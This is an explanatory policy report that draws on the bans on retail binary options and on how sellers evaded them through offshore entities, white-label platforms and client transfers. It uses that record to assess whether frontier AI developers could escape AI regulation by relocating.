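# Regulatory arbitrage and offshore evasion of frontier AI rules, with lessons from the bans on binary options

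## Binary options, the bans on them, and the AI rules that companies might escape

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how a business operates so that a stricter rule does not legally apply to it. Evasion means doing something the rule does cover while hiding it or staying out of the enforcer's reach. Both are old problems in tax, shipping and finance. They now matter for AI too, because several governments have begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A developer can choose where to register, where to put its staff and which subsidiary trains a model, and the model can run in one country for users in another.

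The AI laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so people drafting or enforcing them need evidence from other fields. The bans on retail binary options provide a good deal of it. These options were simple financial bets that companies sold online to the public, often across borders. Regulators in Israel, Europe, Canada and Australia banned them between 2016 and 2021, but many sellers kept operating from elsewhere.

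### How a binary option pays, and why the seller profits

A binary option is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens by a stated time, and little or nothing if it does not. The customer usually bets on a price movement, for example that gold, a currency or a share index will be higher at the end of the contract than at the start. The size of the movement does not affect the payout. The contracts are short, lasting less than six minutes on average at one Australian provider, according to Australia's financial regulator, ASIC (2022).

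Suppose a customer stakes $100 on whether a price will rise or fall over the next few minutes. A correct guess returns the stake plus $71, while a wrong guess returns only $15, a loss of $85. If p is the chance of winning, the customer breaks even when 71p = 85(1 − p), which gives p = 85/156, or 54.5%. But a price is about as likely to fall as to rise over a few minutes, and with a 50% chance of winning, the customer loses an average of $7 per bet (half of $85 minus half of $71). The payout terms give the seller this advantage, which casinos call the house edge, so the seller needs neither luck nor a better forecast to profit.

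A customer can easily be ahead after a few bets, which is part of the appeal, but staying ahead is much harder. *Product Intervention Analysis Measure on Binary Options* (2018), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, examines a contract that costs €100 and pays either €180 or nothing. At even odds, the contract is worth €90. A customer who makes 20 such bets needs at least 12 wins to make a profit, which has a probability of about 25%. That probability falls towards zero as the number of bets grows.

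Real accounts had similar results. On one large provider's standard up-or-down contracts in 2016, customers won 50.7% of their trades, yet 83.3% of accounts lost money over the year. At another firm, customers won 54% of trades and 83% of accounts still lost money. One provider's figures implied between 100 and 200 trades per client in 2016. On the $71 terms above, someone who makes 100 bets at even odds has roughly an 18% chance of coming out ahead. The firms supplied these numbers and no outsider checked them, though a seller would have little reason to exaggerate its customers' losses.

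A product with a negative expected return can still be worth buying. Insurance has one too, and people sensibly buy it because it pays out when they most need the money. ESMA argued that binary options offer no comparable benefit, because an all-or-nothing payment is a poor hedge against a price that can change by any amount, and a contract lasting minutes gives the buyer no share in an asset's growth.

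The customer also usually bets against the seller, not against another investor. The British regulator estimated the revenue firms would lose under a ban by adding up the profits and losses on their customers' accounts, according to the RPC, the committee that reviews such estimates. A firm that takes the other side of every bet and does not hedge has an incentive to manipulate prices, because it gains directly if the price on the screen is slightly wrong at the right moment.

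### The bans, 2016 to 2021

Israel acted first, in March 2016, when the Israel Securities Authority (ISA) decided that the trading platforms it was then licensing could not offer binary options to clients. In its letter, which appears in Globes' *Israel Securities Authority bans binary options*, the ISA called the contracts too complex and too hard to price for retail clients, and the service "similar to a gambling game". The decision protected customers in Israel but did not apply to companies that operated from Israel and sold only abroad.

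Belgium's ban took effect on 18 August 2016. It applied to sales to consumers over electronic systems other than regulated markets and authorised trading facilities. It covered binary options, derivatives with a term under one hour, and leveraged products such as contracts for difference (CFDs), which are bets on a price movement. Firms that sold binary options often sold CFDs too. The *Report on Retail OTC Leveraged Products* (2018) by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, gives the dates and scope of several of these bans.

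On 23 October 2017 the Israeli parliament banned sales to foreigners. Globes' *Knesset bans binary options* (2017) reports that the vote was 51 to none and that the motive was largely reputational, as the ISA's chairman and the police had told legislators that the trade was damaging the country's name. Platforms operating from Israel could no longer serve any customer, "whether in Israel or abroad" (Globes, *Knesset C'tee approves universal binary options ban*). Offenders faced up to two years in prison, according to CTech's *Israeli Parliament Bans Booming Binary Options Industry*, and the industry had about three months to comply.

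The law covered more than the companies whose names customers saw. *Israel's Binary Options Ban* (Woliner, 2017) explained to the trade that the law's definition of "managing a trading platform" included making strategic decisions, setting prices, clearing clients' money and running call centres. Software firms could still write trading software and sell it off the shelf, but they could not run it for a share of the turnover. Lobbying narrowed the law. The ISA's first proposal also covered CFDs and foreign exchange trading, but the final law left them out, though the finance minister may add them with parliament's approval.

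Canada followed in December 2017, in every province and territory except British Columbia. Its rule made it illegal to advertise, offer or sell a binary option with a term shorter than 30 days to any individual, regardless of wealth or expertise. No firm in Canada had been registered to sell binary options even before the ban, which was meant to make it clear to the public that they were illegal. The Canadian Securities Administrators, the council of provincial regulators, called binary options the country's leading type of investment fraud in *Canadian securities regulators announce ban on binary options*.

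The EU-wide ban began on 2 July 2018, under a power EU law had given ESMA from January of that year to prohibit a financial product for three months at a time. The notice from ESMA (2018) forbids marketing, distributing or selling binary options to retail clients, the ordinary customers who, unlike professional clients, get the full protection of financial law. It also forbids knowingly helping to evade the ban. ESMA had considered capping stakes or setting a minimum term instead, but rejected both, mainly because the expected return stays negative whatever the stake, and because national regulators would have had to inspect every contract on offer. A month later, ESMA imposed milder restrictions on CFDs, limiting leverage and requiring a warning about losses.

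*European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018) allowed firms to resume selling some binary options to retail clients from October 2018. A contract qualified if it ran for at least 90 days, had an approved prospectus and left the provider fully hedged, with no profit beyond its disclosed fees. The decision also exempted contracts on which the customer could not lose money. The ordinary online binary option met almost none of these conditions.

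ESMA let its ban lapse at the end of 1 July 2019 because most national regulators had by then adopted permanent ones (JD Supra, 2019). Britain's ban had applied since 2 April and was wider, because it included binary options in the form of tradable securities. Germany's regulator announced that its prohibition would continue from 2 July, according to Finance Magnates' *BaFin to Implement Permanent Binary Options Measures*. The French regulator, the AMF, justified a national measure by citing retail clients' high and systematic losses and the providers' conflicts of interest.

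Cyprus mattered because well-known binary options firms operated from there, and a firm licensed in one EU country can serve customers in all of them. The Cypriot ban, due on 7 July 2019, covered sales "in or from Cyprus". ESMA's *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2019) approved the measure and accepted a gap of a few days between the old EU ban and the Cypriot one. ESMA was more concerned that providers could sell to the rest of the EU from any member state that failed to match the old ban. It also asked the Cypriot central bank to adopt a parallel rule, because the securities regulator's ban did not cover banks.

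Australia was the last to ban binary options, on 3 May 2021. By ASIC's figures, roughly three in four active retail clients (74% to 77%) had made a loss over the preceding 13 months, and retail accounts together were down A$14 million. ASIC later extended the ban to 1 October 2031 and reported that it had worked, at least among licensed firms.

These rules differ most in which customers they protect. A ban on sales to residents does not by itself stop a company from selling to everyone else from the same office, so Israel needed a second ban.

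### What enforcers wrote down

IOSCO's report of September 2018 is the main record of what regulators tried against the sellers. It grew out of a fact-finding study of December 2016 and covers binary options, CFDs and a similar kind of currency contract. IOSCO cannot give its members orders, so the report offers three toolkits. The first contains nine policy measures, from licensing to an outright ban, and the second covers investor education. The third, which focuses mostly on unlicensed binary options firms, sets out five approaches to enforcement: formal action, cooperation between authorities, laws that make cases easier to bring, intelligence gathering, and contact with the banks, app stores and advertisers that the sellers relied on.

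The IOSCO report's main weakness as evidence is that its cases come from the regulators themselves. It covers what they did and how the sellers were set up well, but has much less evidence on whether customers ended up losing less. IOSCO did recognize one danger in its own advice, which is that a ban removes the licensed firms first and may leave the unlicensed ones as the only sellers.

### Arbitrage, evasion and fraud

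For some years an Israeli binary options company could stay within Israeli law by refusing Israeli customers, a pure form of regulatory arbitrage. Two lawyers, Porat and Woliner (2016), explain in *Is Israel Cracking Down on Binary Options Technology Providers Too?* that the ISA's staff had taken the position that a company based in Israel needed no licence if all its customers lived elsewhere. When the ISA moved to close this gap, some providers began to relocate, "with our assistance", as Porat and Woliner put it. Because the two were advertising a service, their article is better evidence that firms moved than of how many did.

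A sale that is legal in the home jurisdiction, where a company is really run, can still be illegal in the host jurisdiction, where its customers are. A single sale can therefore be arbitrage against one country's law and evasion of another's. US law allows retail sales of binary options only on a registered exchange, wherever the seller is based. Banc de Binary, a group with companies in Israel, Cyprus and the Seychelles, sold them to Americans off-exchange, which was evasion because the US rule covered those sales. In March 2016 a federal court ordered the group and its principal to pay more than $9 million, according to *Federal Court Orders Banc de Binary Ltd., ET Binary Options Ltd* (2016), a release from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator.

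Plain fraud is different from exploiting a gap between two countries' rules, because it would have been illegal even if every country had licensed binary options. Some platforms wired deposits straight to an offshore account and displayed invented prices, with no trading behind them. Others adjusted the software so that a new customer won at first, deposited more, and then lost it. The CFTC's *Release Number 7414-16* (2016) lists refusing to credit accounts or return money among the warning signs.

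In practice the categories overlapped. EZTD, which was incorporated in the US but did most of its business in Cyprus and Israel, settled US charges without admitting or denying the findings. The charges were that it had failed to register and had misled customers about how profitable its options were. Counts of offenders also combine the categories. Canadian regulators identified more than 300 illegal platforms operating from 30 jurisdictions, and IOSCO uses "illegally offering" for both unlicensed firms and swindlers. Such counts therefore do not show how many real businesses moved to escape a rule.

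Some methods worked against binary options firms because the firms were stealing, which seriously limits the comparison with AI. Theft is a crime nearly everywhere, so police forces cooperate against it, and card networks and app stores have their own reasons to drop a thief. A frontier developer that skips a safety filing hasn't stolen from anyone, and the government of the country it moves to may welcome it. The same methods may therefore do little against an AI company with a real product and a willing host country. The behaviour of firms that paid out winnings and held a licence somewhere, but looked for a less strict one, is a better guide.

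### What the AI rules require in December 2026

The bans on binary options outlawed the main product of the firms that sold them, but no major AI law does this to frontier developers. The nearest parallel is a narrow EU ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of people. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It was added by an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review described that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

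One group of rules limits access to chips and computing power. The United States requires export licences for advanced AI chips, and since 19 November 2026 the requirement has also covered chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's November 2026 note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

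Most of the law in force imposes duties on companies but leaves them free to release what they build. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires a published framework, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

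Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. From 2028 it requires an annual independent audit, which no other state had required when the governor signed the bill, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU AI Act applies more widely, to providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and to deployers, who use it in their work. Deployers' heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began in August 2025.

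In the United States, mandatory approval before release is only a proposal. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three federal proposals in its December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

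The difference helps predict who would leave. Publishing a framework and paying an auditor cost a large developer little relative to its revenue. A refusal of approval could cost it all American sales of a new model, which is much closer to what the binary options firms faced. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three.

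## How binary options providers got round the bans

A binary options customer dealt with a brand, which was little more than a name, a website and people on the phone. Several companies, often in different countries, did the work behind it, and most of the ways round the bans depended on splitting the work between them.

### Six functions in several countries

Selling binary options online involved six functions. A contracting company took the other side of customers' bets, and a software supplier provided the trading screen. Call centre staff persuaded people to deposit money, then to deposit more. Marketing affiliates brought in visitors and earned a commission for each one who became a paying customer. A payment processor handled the card payments, and the money ended up in a bank account that might belong to another company.

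The Cartu group had most of these functions under common ownership but in separate companies. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) alleges that three Canadian brothers ran brands called BeeOptions, Glenridge Capital and Rumelia between 2013 and 2018. The salespeople worked for an Israeli company in Tel Aviv. An Irish company, Greymountain, processed card payments for these brands and for brands owned by others, and the group's payment business handled more than $165 million in all. Greymountain then sent profits to the brothers' companies in Seychelles, Belize, the British Virgin Islands and Britain. The transfers listed in the complaint total between $9.0 million and $9.3 million for each brother from September 2014 to January 2017.

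In an order that the CFTC obtained in 2024, a US court accepted some of these allegations, finding that Jonathan Cartu had acted through "dozens of off-shore entities". It also found that he had used the Seychelles company to open accounts, sign contracts and conceal money.

Other groups loosely followed a similar pattern. Call centres and software firms clustered in Israel. The contracting company was often in Cyprus if the group wanted an EU licence, or on a small island if it did not. Affiliates could work from anywhere. The Cartus' payment companies were in Britain and Ireland, presumably because banks and card networks trusted companies there more than companies in Belize. FinanceFeeds, a trade news site with strong opinions on the subject, wrote that almost all the brands had Israeli owners and service centres, wherever the brands were based. It gave no count, but several of the US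 cases fit the description.

Honest firms also split up their work. Several of the 21 regulators that replied to a survey of IOSCO's members (IOSCO, 2016) reported that firms, especially small new ones, outsourced their trading systems, marketing, customer sign-up and even the safekeeping of clients' money. Germany's regulator had noticed that larger firms tended to keep marketing in-house and that their advertising was less likely to mislead.

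Each authority saw only part of a group like the Cartus'. American and Canadian regulators could find a website and some angry customers, but had no office to inspect. Israeli officials could visit the call centre, though for years the ISA's staff held that a business without Israeli customers needed no licence. Irish authorities could see a payment company with many merchants, and Seychelles authorities could see a registered company that did no visible business there. No part looked like an illegal options dealer by itself. The CFTC needed help from abroad to put the parts together, and it thanked regulators from at least nine other countries when it announced the 2024 judgment.

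### Offshore companies, mail drops and new names

Registering a company offshore gave a group a legal entity that could sign contracts and open bank accounts, in a place where the business would face little scrutiny. The Yukom group, which US authorities also pursued, had offices in Israel and Mauritius. But the company behind its BinaryBook brand was registered in Anguilla, Britain, St Vincent and the Grenadines and Gibraltar, and two Marshall Islands companies were behind its other brands, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2019).

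Registering a company offshore only records that it exists, while an offshore licence means that a financial regulator has authorized it to do business. Finance Magnates described Belize and Vanuatu as hubs for offshore regulation of currency trading and binary options. A broker with a licence from such a place could truthfully call itself regulated, but the licence gave it no right to sell in Canada or France.

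Some firms didn't need to move to an offshore haven, because gaps in the laws of other countries let them operate there. Israel's gap was the best known, but other IOSCO members also reported firms based in countries that banned sales to locals and didn't supervise sales to foreigners. British law classified binary options as gambling until January 2018, so the Gambling Commission licensed the sellers and the financial regulator had no authority over them.

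Brokers' websites often gave the address of a virtual office or a mail drop, a place that receives post for companies with no staff there. IOSCO listed this among the main obstacles to enforcement. A regulator that cannot find a firm's premises cannot inspect them or question the people who work there. Some firms gave false addresses. Others paid their domain registrar for a privacy service, which put the registrar's details in the public record of website ownership in place of their own. The brand, the web address and the company often had three unrelated names, so a customer who wanted to complain might not know whom to complain about.

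Firms could also close and reopen under another name cheaply, because a new firm could buy trading software off the shelf, register a domain and start selling with very low fixed costs. It could also keep the old firm's staff, customer list and bank contacts. IOSCO reported that regulators struggled to identify a firm before it closed and came back as a new entity. The Cartu group's payment companies show how quickly one entity could follow another. According to the CFTC, a British company processed payments for the group's brands in 2013 and 2014, and Greymountain opened in May 2014 and went into liquidation in July 2017, by which time a subsidiary or successor called MegaCharge had existed for more than a year. IOSCO gave no figure for how many firms reopened this way.

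A more respectable option was to get a licence in one EU country. The licence works as a "passport" that lets a firm sell in the rest of the EU without an office there, as long as it notifies its own regulator. That regulator does most of the supervising, although complaints tend to go to the authorities where the customers live. Germany's regulator told IOSCO that small firms based elsewhere in the EU might use up to 200 introducing brokers (outside agents who bring in clients) at once. A regulator in a small country would then have to watch 200 sellers working abroad, many of them in a language its staff may not read. None of this was illegal in itself. The passport stopped being useful for ordinary binary options in July 2018, when ESMA's ban took effect in every member state.

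### SpotOption and the ready-made brand

SpotOption, a company in Ramat Gan, Israel, was the best-known supplier of white-label platforms, ready-made trading software that one vendor provides to many brands. It claimed to supply more than 100 brands in a press release (SpotOption, 2012), and by 2016 it claimed about 300.

The fullest description of SpotOption's business is in the SEC's *Complaint* (2021), in which the US securities regulator accuses the company and two of its executives of fraud. SpotOption gave clients a customized website, access to the trading platform, hosting, card processing, a customer database and phone apps. It also provided a plan for setting up a call centre, with sales scripts and pay formulas for the staff, and assigned each client an account manager. It advertised that a new brand could be running in four to six weeks.

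In return, the brand paid SpotOption a fixed start-up fee and then a monthly fee. The SEC describes the monthly fee as generally a percentage of net deposits, meaning customers' deposits that month minus their withdrawals. Other accounts put it at up to 12.5% of the brand's revenue, which is much the same basis, because a brand's revenue was the money its customers never got back. Across all SpotOption's brands, customers withdrew only 18% to 25% of what they deposited each month between December 2014 and June 2016. So of every $100 deposited, the brand kept about $75 to $82 and, at the top rate, owed SpotOption $9 or $10 of it.

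Under this arrangement, a new brand cost little to start or lose. Its owners did not have to write software or find a card processor, and they owed little if the brand failed because the main fee rose and fell with deposits. If a regulator published a warning about the name, the owners could pay another start-up fee and be back under a new name within weeks. The warning did not affect the company that owned the software, which was the expensive part. Restarting is this cheap only for a business that owns almost nothing, so the record may not apply to AI companies that depend on chips, models and scarce staff.

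It is uncertain how much of the market SpotOption supplied. The company claimed 70%, while Mizrahi (2016), in *SpotOption Founder*, put it at 50%. A year later, people close to the company told an Israeli newspaper that it had 5% of a market worth about $200 million a year, according to Finance Magnates' *SpotOption Revenues Reached Only $47.8 Million in 2016, Report*. That last estimate is hard to believe, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million and SpotOption's audited revenue for 2016 was $47.8 million. If all of that revenue had come from the monthly fee at the top rate of 12.5%, the brands would have taken in about $380 million, and a lower rate would imply even more. Allowing for start-up fees and other income would reduce that figure, but probably not to anywhere near $10 million. The industry was also lobbying against an Israeli ban at the time, which gave it a reason to look small.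 Since the 70% claim came from the company's own advertising, the safest conclusion is that SpotOption was a very large supplier, but no outsider has established its exact share.

SpotOption could see much more of the business than any regulator could. It had access to each brand's customer database, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and nationalities, and its executives received reports ranking the brands by profit. It could also change a customer's chances of winning. The SEC alleges that SpotOption's staff labelled customers as low, medium or high risk, and that brands asked for the high setting when a customer was winning too much, and for the low setting before a salesperson sought a bigger deposit.

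SpotOption said publicly that it sold technology and that each client was responsible for checking the law where it did business. Its alleged conduct towards American customers makes that hard to accept. The SEC alleges that after US agencies began suing firms in the industry, SpotOption told the brands that sold to Americans to move their websites to other companies' servers, but continued to let those same Americans trade on its platform. If the allegation is right, SpotOption knew that serving Americans was legally risky and removed only its most visible connection to them.

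Pressure in Israel eventually led SpotOption to announce that its binary options platform would shut down in late January 2018. The company had already cut staff in Israel and moved work to other countries, while keeping research and development at its headquarters, Golovtchenko reports in *SpotOption Cuts Staff in Israel, Shifts Focus Abroad*. SpotOption's founder said brands that wanted to continue could go to "one of the many other platform providers outside of Israel", according to Finance Magnates' *Israeli Regulations Lead to SpotOption Halting Binary Options Activity*. Shutting down a shared supplier can therefore disrupt hundreds of brands at once, but only until they find another.

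### Jason Scharf's companies

Jason Scharf, of Valley Village, California, sold binary options under the brand name Citrades. In its July 2017 *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, the CFTC accused Scharf and four companies of taking at least $16 million from at least 8,000 customers since June 2013. That is about $2,000 each, and most of the customers were American.

| Company | Registered in | Alleged role | Status in July 2017 |
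|---|---|---|---|
| CIT Investments Ltd. | Anguilla | Registered owner of the Citrades website; received customers' wire transfers | Dissolved November 2016 |
| Brevspand EOOD | Bulgaria | Registered owner of a second website, AutoTradingBinary; received wire transfers; paid for marketing | Active |
| CIT Investments LLC | Nevada | Received money brought back to the US; paid for marketing | Dissolved June 2015 |
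| A&J Media Partners, Inc. | California | Billing and technical contact for AutoTradingBinary; received money brought back to the US | Dissolved June 2015 |

The CFTC (2017) also listed a Marshall Islands company with the same name as the Anguillan one, CIT Investments Ltd., so a customer or bank that knew only the name could not tell which company it was dealing with.

It was hard to tell which company had contracted with a customer. The website pointed to Anguilla, but the CFTC alleged that Scharf signed contracts on behalf of all the companies, so the name on a document was a poor guide to who had made the promise. One customer deposited $100,000 relying on a written agreement that guaranteed at least 6.75% a month, and recovered nothing.

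Customers either wired money to overseas accounts belonging to companies such as the Bulgarian and Anguillan ones, or emailed their card details for Citrades to charge. Most of the money stayed abroad, but some occasionally came back to Scharf, members of Scharf's family or the two American companies.

Scharf controlled the bank accounts and the websites, and paid for the Citrades domain with a personal credit card. That payment linked a website in an Anguillan company's name to a person in California. The CFTC concluded that even the Bulgarian company, whose address in Sofia was only a mailing address, did business from Scharf's home. The trade site LeapRate understood that the companies operated from Tel Aviv and Sofia, but gave no source. Both accounts could be partly right if the owner was in one place and the sales staff in another.

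Scharf's second website, AutoTradingBinary, offered to copy experts' trades into a customer's account. It claimed to have no connection with any broker, but it directed the people who signed up to Citrades.

Much of the other marketing came from Zilmil, a company in Jacksonville, Florida, owned by Michael Shah. Zilmil sold programs that placed trades automatically, and customers had to deposit money with a binary options website before they could use one. The CFTC alleged that Zilmil designed the programs to lose. A website's operator wrote approvingly to Shah that one program was "crushing people like immediately". Zilmil earned up to $450 for each new depositor and received at least $500,000 from Citrades, which implies that it sent Citrades at least 1,100 customers.

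Zilmil also worked for Citrades' competitors. FinanceFeeds' *CFTC seeks to impose monetary penalty of $56m on binary options marketers* names a dozen brands that Zilmil promoted, including Banc de Binary. In a group of related cases, the CFTC estimated that advertising by affiliates of this kind had reached hundreds of millions of prospective customers. About 100,000 opened accounts, with first deposits totalling at least $25 million, or roughly $250 each. Closing one brand did little to stop affiliates, because they could direct the same visitors to another.

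The trading software probably came from SpotOption in Israel, since the SEC names CiTrades among SpotOption's brands and alleges that a SpotOption executive negotiated the fees with CiTrades' owner. CiTrades was a largely American business, with an owner in California and advertising from Florida, but the foreign companies involved made it look foreign. Its American customers dealt with a website registered to a company in Anguilla, a bank account in Bulgaria and, probably, Israeli software.

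Three of the four companies in the table had been dissolved by the time the CFTC filed its complaint, but the websites were still taking customers. The CFTC treated all four as a "common enterprise", arguing that they shared owners, managers, marketing and income and mixed their funds. Under that theory each company is liable for what the others did, so it matters less which one the customer paid.

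Scharf and the Californian company later agreed to a partial settlement without admitting or denying the allegations, according to FinanceFeeds' *CFTC offers settlement to binary options firm Citrades*. Nikolova's *CFTC asks Court to impose monetary penalty of $13.4m* reports that the CFTC asked the court for a default judgment against the other three. Courts give a default judgment when a defendant does not contest the case, and a dissolved company in Anguilla may have had nothing left to defend.

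### How many platforms there were

The best public counts of illegal platforms are in IOSCO's 2018 report. It lists at least 300 binary options platforms aimed at Canadians and 455 platforms aimed at French customers, which France's AMF had found since 2010, at a rate of about one a week. The French figure also includes currency trading and CFD platforms, so the two counts can't be compared directly.

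Both figures count platforms, and almost certainly fewer businesses ran them. The Cartu and Yukom groups each had three brands, Scharf had two websites, and a business that reopened under a new name would count twice. But regulators could only count the platforms they found. The CFTC keeps a public list of foreign firms that solicit Americans without registering, and one update in April 2017 added 71 names.

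According to the AMF's reply to IOSCO, 46% of all new financial advertisements in France in the first half of 2015, counting those for banking and insurance, were for currency trading, CFDs or binary options. Many of these will have come from licensed firms, and a French customer would have had trouble telling an illegal platform's advertisements from theirs.

### What licensed brokers did after the EU measures of 2018

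Licensed brokers had more to lose than Scharf did, and their responses to the rules were milder. Most of the evidence about those responses concerns CFDs, which ESMA had restricted but not banned.

The most relevant response was to move clients to another company in the same group. Many CFD brokers had one company with an EU licence and another with a licence somewhere less strict. When ESMA renewed its limits on CFDs, it reported that some providers were advertising to retail clients that they could move their accounts to a group company outside the EU. It warned about such practices again in July 2019. A client who moved might see the same brand and trading screen, but would have a new contract with a foreign company that did not have to follow ESMA's limits on leverage.

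EU law allows a foreign firm to serve a customer who approaches it entirely on their own initiative, which is known as reverse solicitation. A broker can hardly rely on this exemption if it has just emailed its clients to suggest moving their accounts offshore. ESMA warned about firms making such offers, but its warnings don't show how many clients accepted.

Some CFD brokers avoided the leverage limits, which protected only retail clients, by having clients reclassified as professionals. EU rules let individuals request professional treatment if they met two of three tests: frequent large trades over the past year, a portfolio above €500,000, or at least a year's relevant work in finance. ESMA found that brokers were also promoting this option. It was legitimate for experienced traders, but it gave brokers a reason to encourage applications from people who barely met the tests or did not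 understand what protection they were giving up.

The evidence suggests that binary options brokers switched products, and it dates from just before the EU ban. When SpotOption closed its platform, Finance Magnates reported that it told the brokers using it to end their contracts or switch to other trading services, mostly CFDs. A broker that switched to CFDs avoided ESMA's ban in July 2018 but faced the CFD limits a month later. It might then have moved its clients abroad, as other CFD brokers did, but that is a guess. The evidence of licensed firms moving clients offshore concerns CFDs, and using it to predict what a licensed binary options firm would have done assumes that firms respond to a ban in the same way as to a restriction.

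### Which methods were lawful

Several of the methods were legal in themselves. A company may register in Seychelles, rent its software, outsource its call centre, sell across the EU on a Cypriot licence or replace a banned product with a permitted one. These methods are regulatory arbitrage, and a government that wants to stop them has to change the rules.

The legality of the next group is harder to judge because it depended on facts that outsiders could rarely see. Moving a client to an offshore affiliate was defensible if the client had asked for it, but much less so if the broker had suggested it. Professional status depended on whether the client really met the tests. Many small businesses legally use mail-drop addresses, but these can also hide where a business is run. A software supplier could plausibly leave compliance to its clients until it learned that they were breaking the law,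 but SpotOption had access to its clients' customer databases, so ignorance was a poor excuse.

Selling binary options to Americans off-exchange, or to Canadians without registration, was evasion even if the seller paid every winner promptly. Regulators also accused many of the businesses in the US cases of committing fraud by inventing testimonials, tampering with customers' chances of winning and refusing withdrawals. Offshore companies and borrowed addresses made it slower and more expensive to prove who was responsible, but they did not make any of this legal.

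## Judging which AI companies could move, and what would hold them in place

A binary options brand could reopen under a new name within weeks because it owned almost nothing. Whether an AI company could do the same depends on what it needs to keep running, which varies greatly between companies. Someone drafting a rule can judge the threat of a company moving by listing those needs, working out what each would cost to move and who would notice, and comparing the total cost of moving with the cost of obeying the rule.

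A company can "leave" in three ways. It can stop selling in a country, or hold one product back there, while staying where it is. It can move its headquarters and staff abroad. Or it can move a single activity, such as training a model, and keep everything else in place. Regulators wanted binary options sellers to leave their markets, so a withdrawal was a success. The rule fails if a company moves abroad and still serves the same customers.

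### What would have to move

| | Binary options brand | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | A new offshore company is cheap, and its entry in a register reveals little | Registration is cheap, but investors, tax offices and the press would notice at once |
| Staff | Salespeople work from scripts, so the owner can hire new ones elsewhere | Hundreds or thousands of people, many of them hard to replace; impossible to hide |
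| Chips | None, because the software supplier provides the hosting | Possibly millions, in large data centres and subject to export controls |
| Model weights | None | Quick to copy, and easy to hide until someone uses the copy |
| Money | Card processors and offshore accounts, each of which sees part of the flow | Large investors and global banks, which know their client well |
| Customers | Affiliates can send new ones to any website | They can stay if the service stays available, but large business customers would ask questions |

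Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the only part of a frontier developer that is as easy to move as a binary options brand, because they are just a very large file. But weights need chips to run on, and a service with millions of users needs a lot of chips. A company can move only as easily as the least mobile thing it needs. For a frontier developer, that is probably its chips, followed by its staff and its funding. A company that downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to copy, and rents chips by the hour may have nothing comparable to hold it in place.

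### How a state and a company respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* describes the choice as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology. It usually starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has police, staff and information. Second, the company complies, evades the rule or withdraws from the market. "Evasion" here means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the first country, so it includes legal arbitrage. Third, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. The steps can repeat, and they end in one of four ways: no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal.

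The third step affects the second, because a company deciding whether to move has to estimate the chance that the state will still be able to apply the rule to it. Call that chance q, and suppose that obeying the rule costs C and moving costs M. A company that stays pays C, while one that moves pays M + qC on average, so moving is worthwhile only if M is less than (1 − q)C. If compliance costs $10 million and the state has an even chance of reaching the company, the move has to cost less than $5 million. A business that can restart for a start-up fee easily meets that condition. A frontier developer would fall far short of it if the rule only required a published framework and an audit, but a rule that could block its main product would make C far larger. The formula leaves out penalties and lost goodwill, which make moving less attractive.

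Lancieri and colleagues expect the cost of moving to depend heavily on whether a business has large physical assets, because a state can seize a factory or stop goods at a port. Digital services are much harder to control this way, and gambling websites have long served countries where online gambling is illegal. A company may also need to carry out only one activity in the friendlier country. For Google Books, its searchable library of scanned books, Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence to copyright claims, and then showed the results to Europeans. A developer could similarly try training a model where the law allows it and selling access elsewhere.

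States can also respond to relocation. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever the server is. Congress passed it after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI. Lancieri and colleagues think relocation is fairly rare even among digital firms, partly because firms expect states to respond this way.

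Other governments complicate the game because a country can gain jobs and tax revenue by offering lighter rules. The article gives the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs. For AI, the article predicts a mix of separate national regimes and occasional cooperation, with neither the United States nor the EU able to impose its rules on everyone. The model is useful for sorting cases, but it contains no estimates of what moving costs, so it can't be used to predict how many AI companies would move.

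### Whether a frontier developer could leave the United States

The most detailed argument about a full departure is in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It considers a developer that wants to escape the US government's power altogether, perhaps because of strict federal rules or a political dispute. The developer would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it. Redwood Research argues that the president could stop the move under existing law, without a vote in Congress, and probably would.

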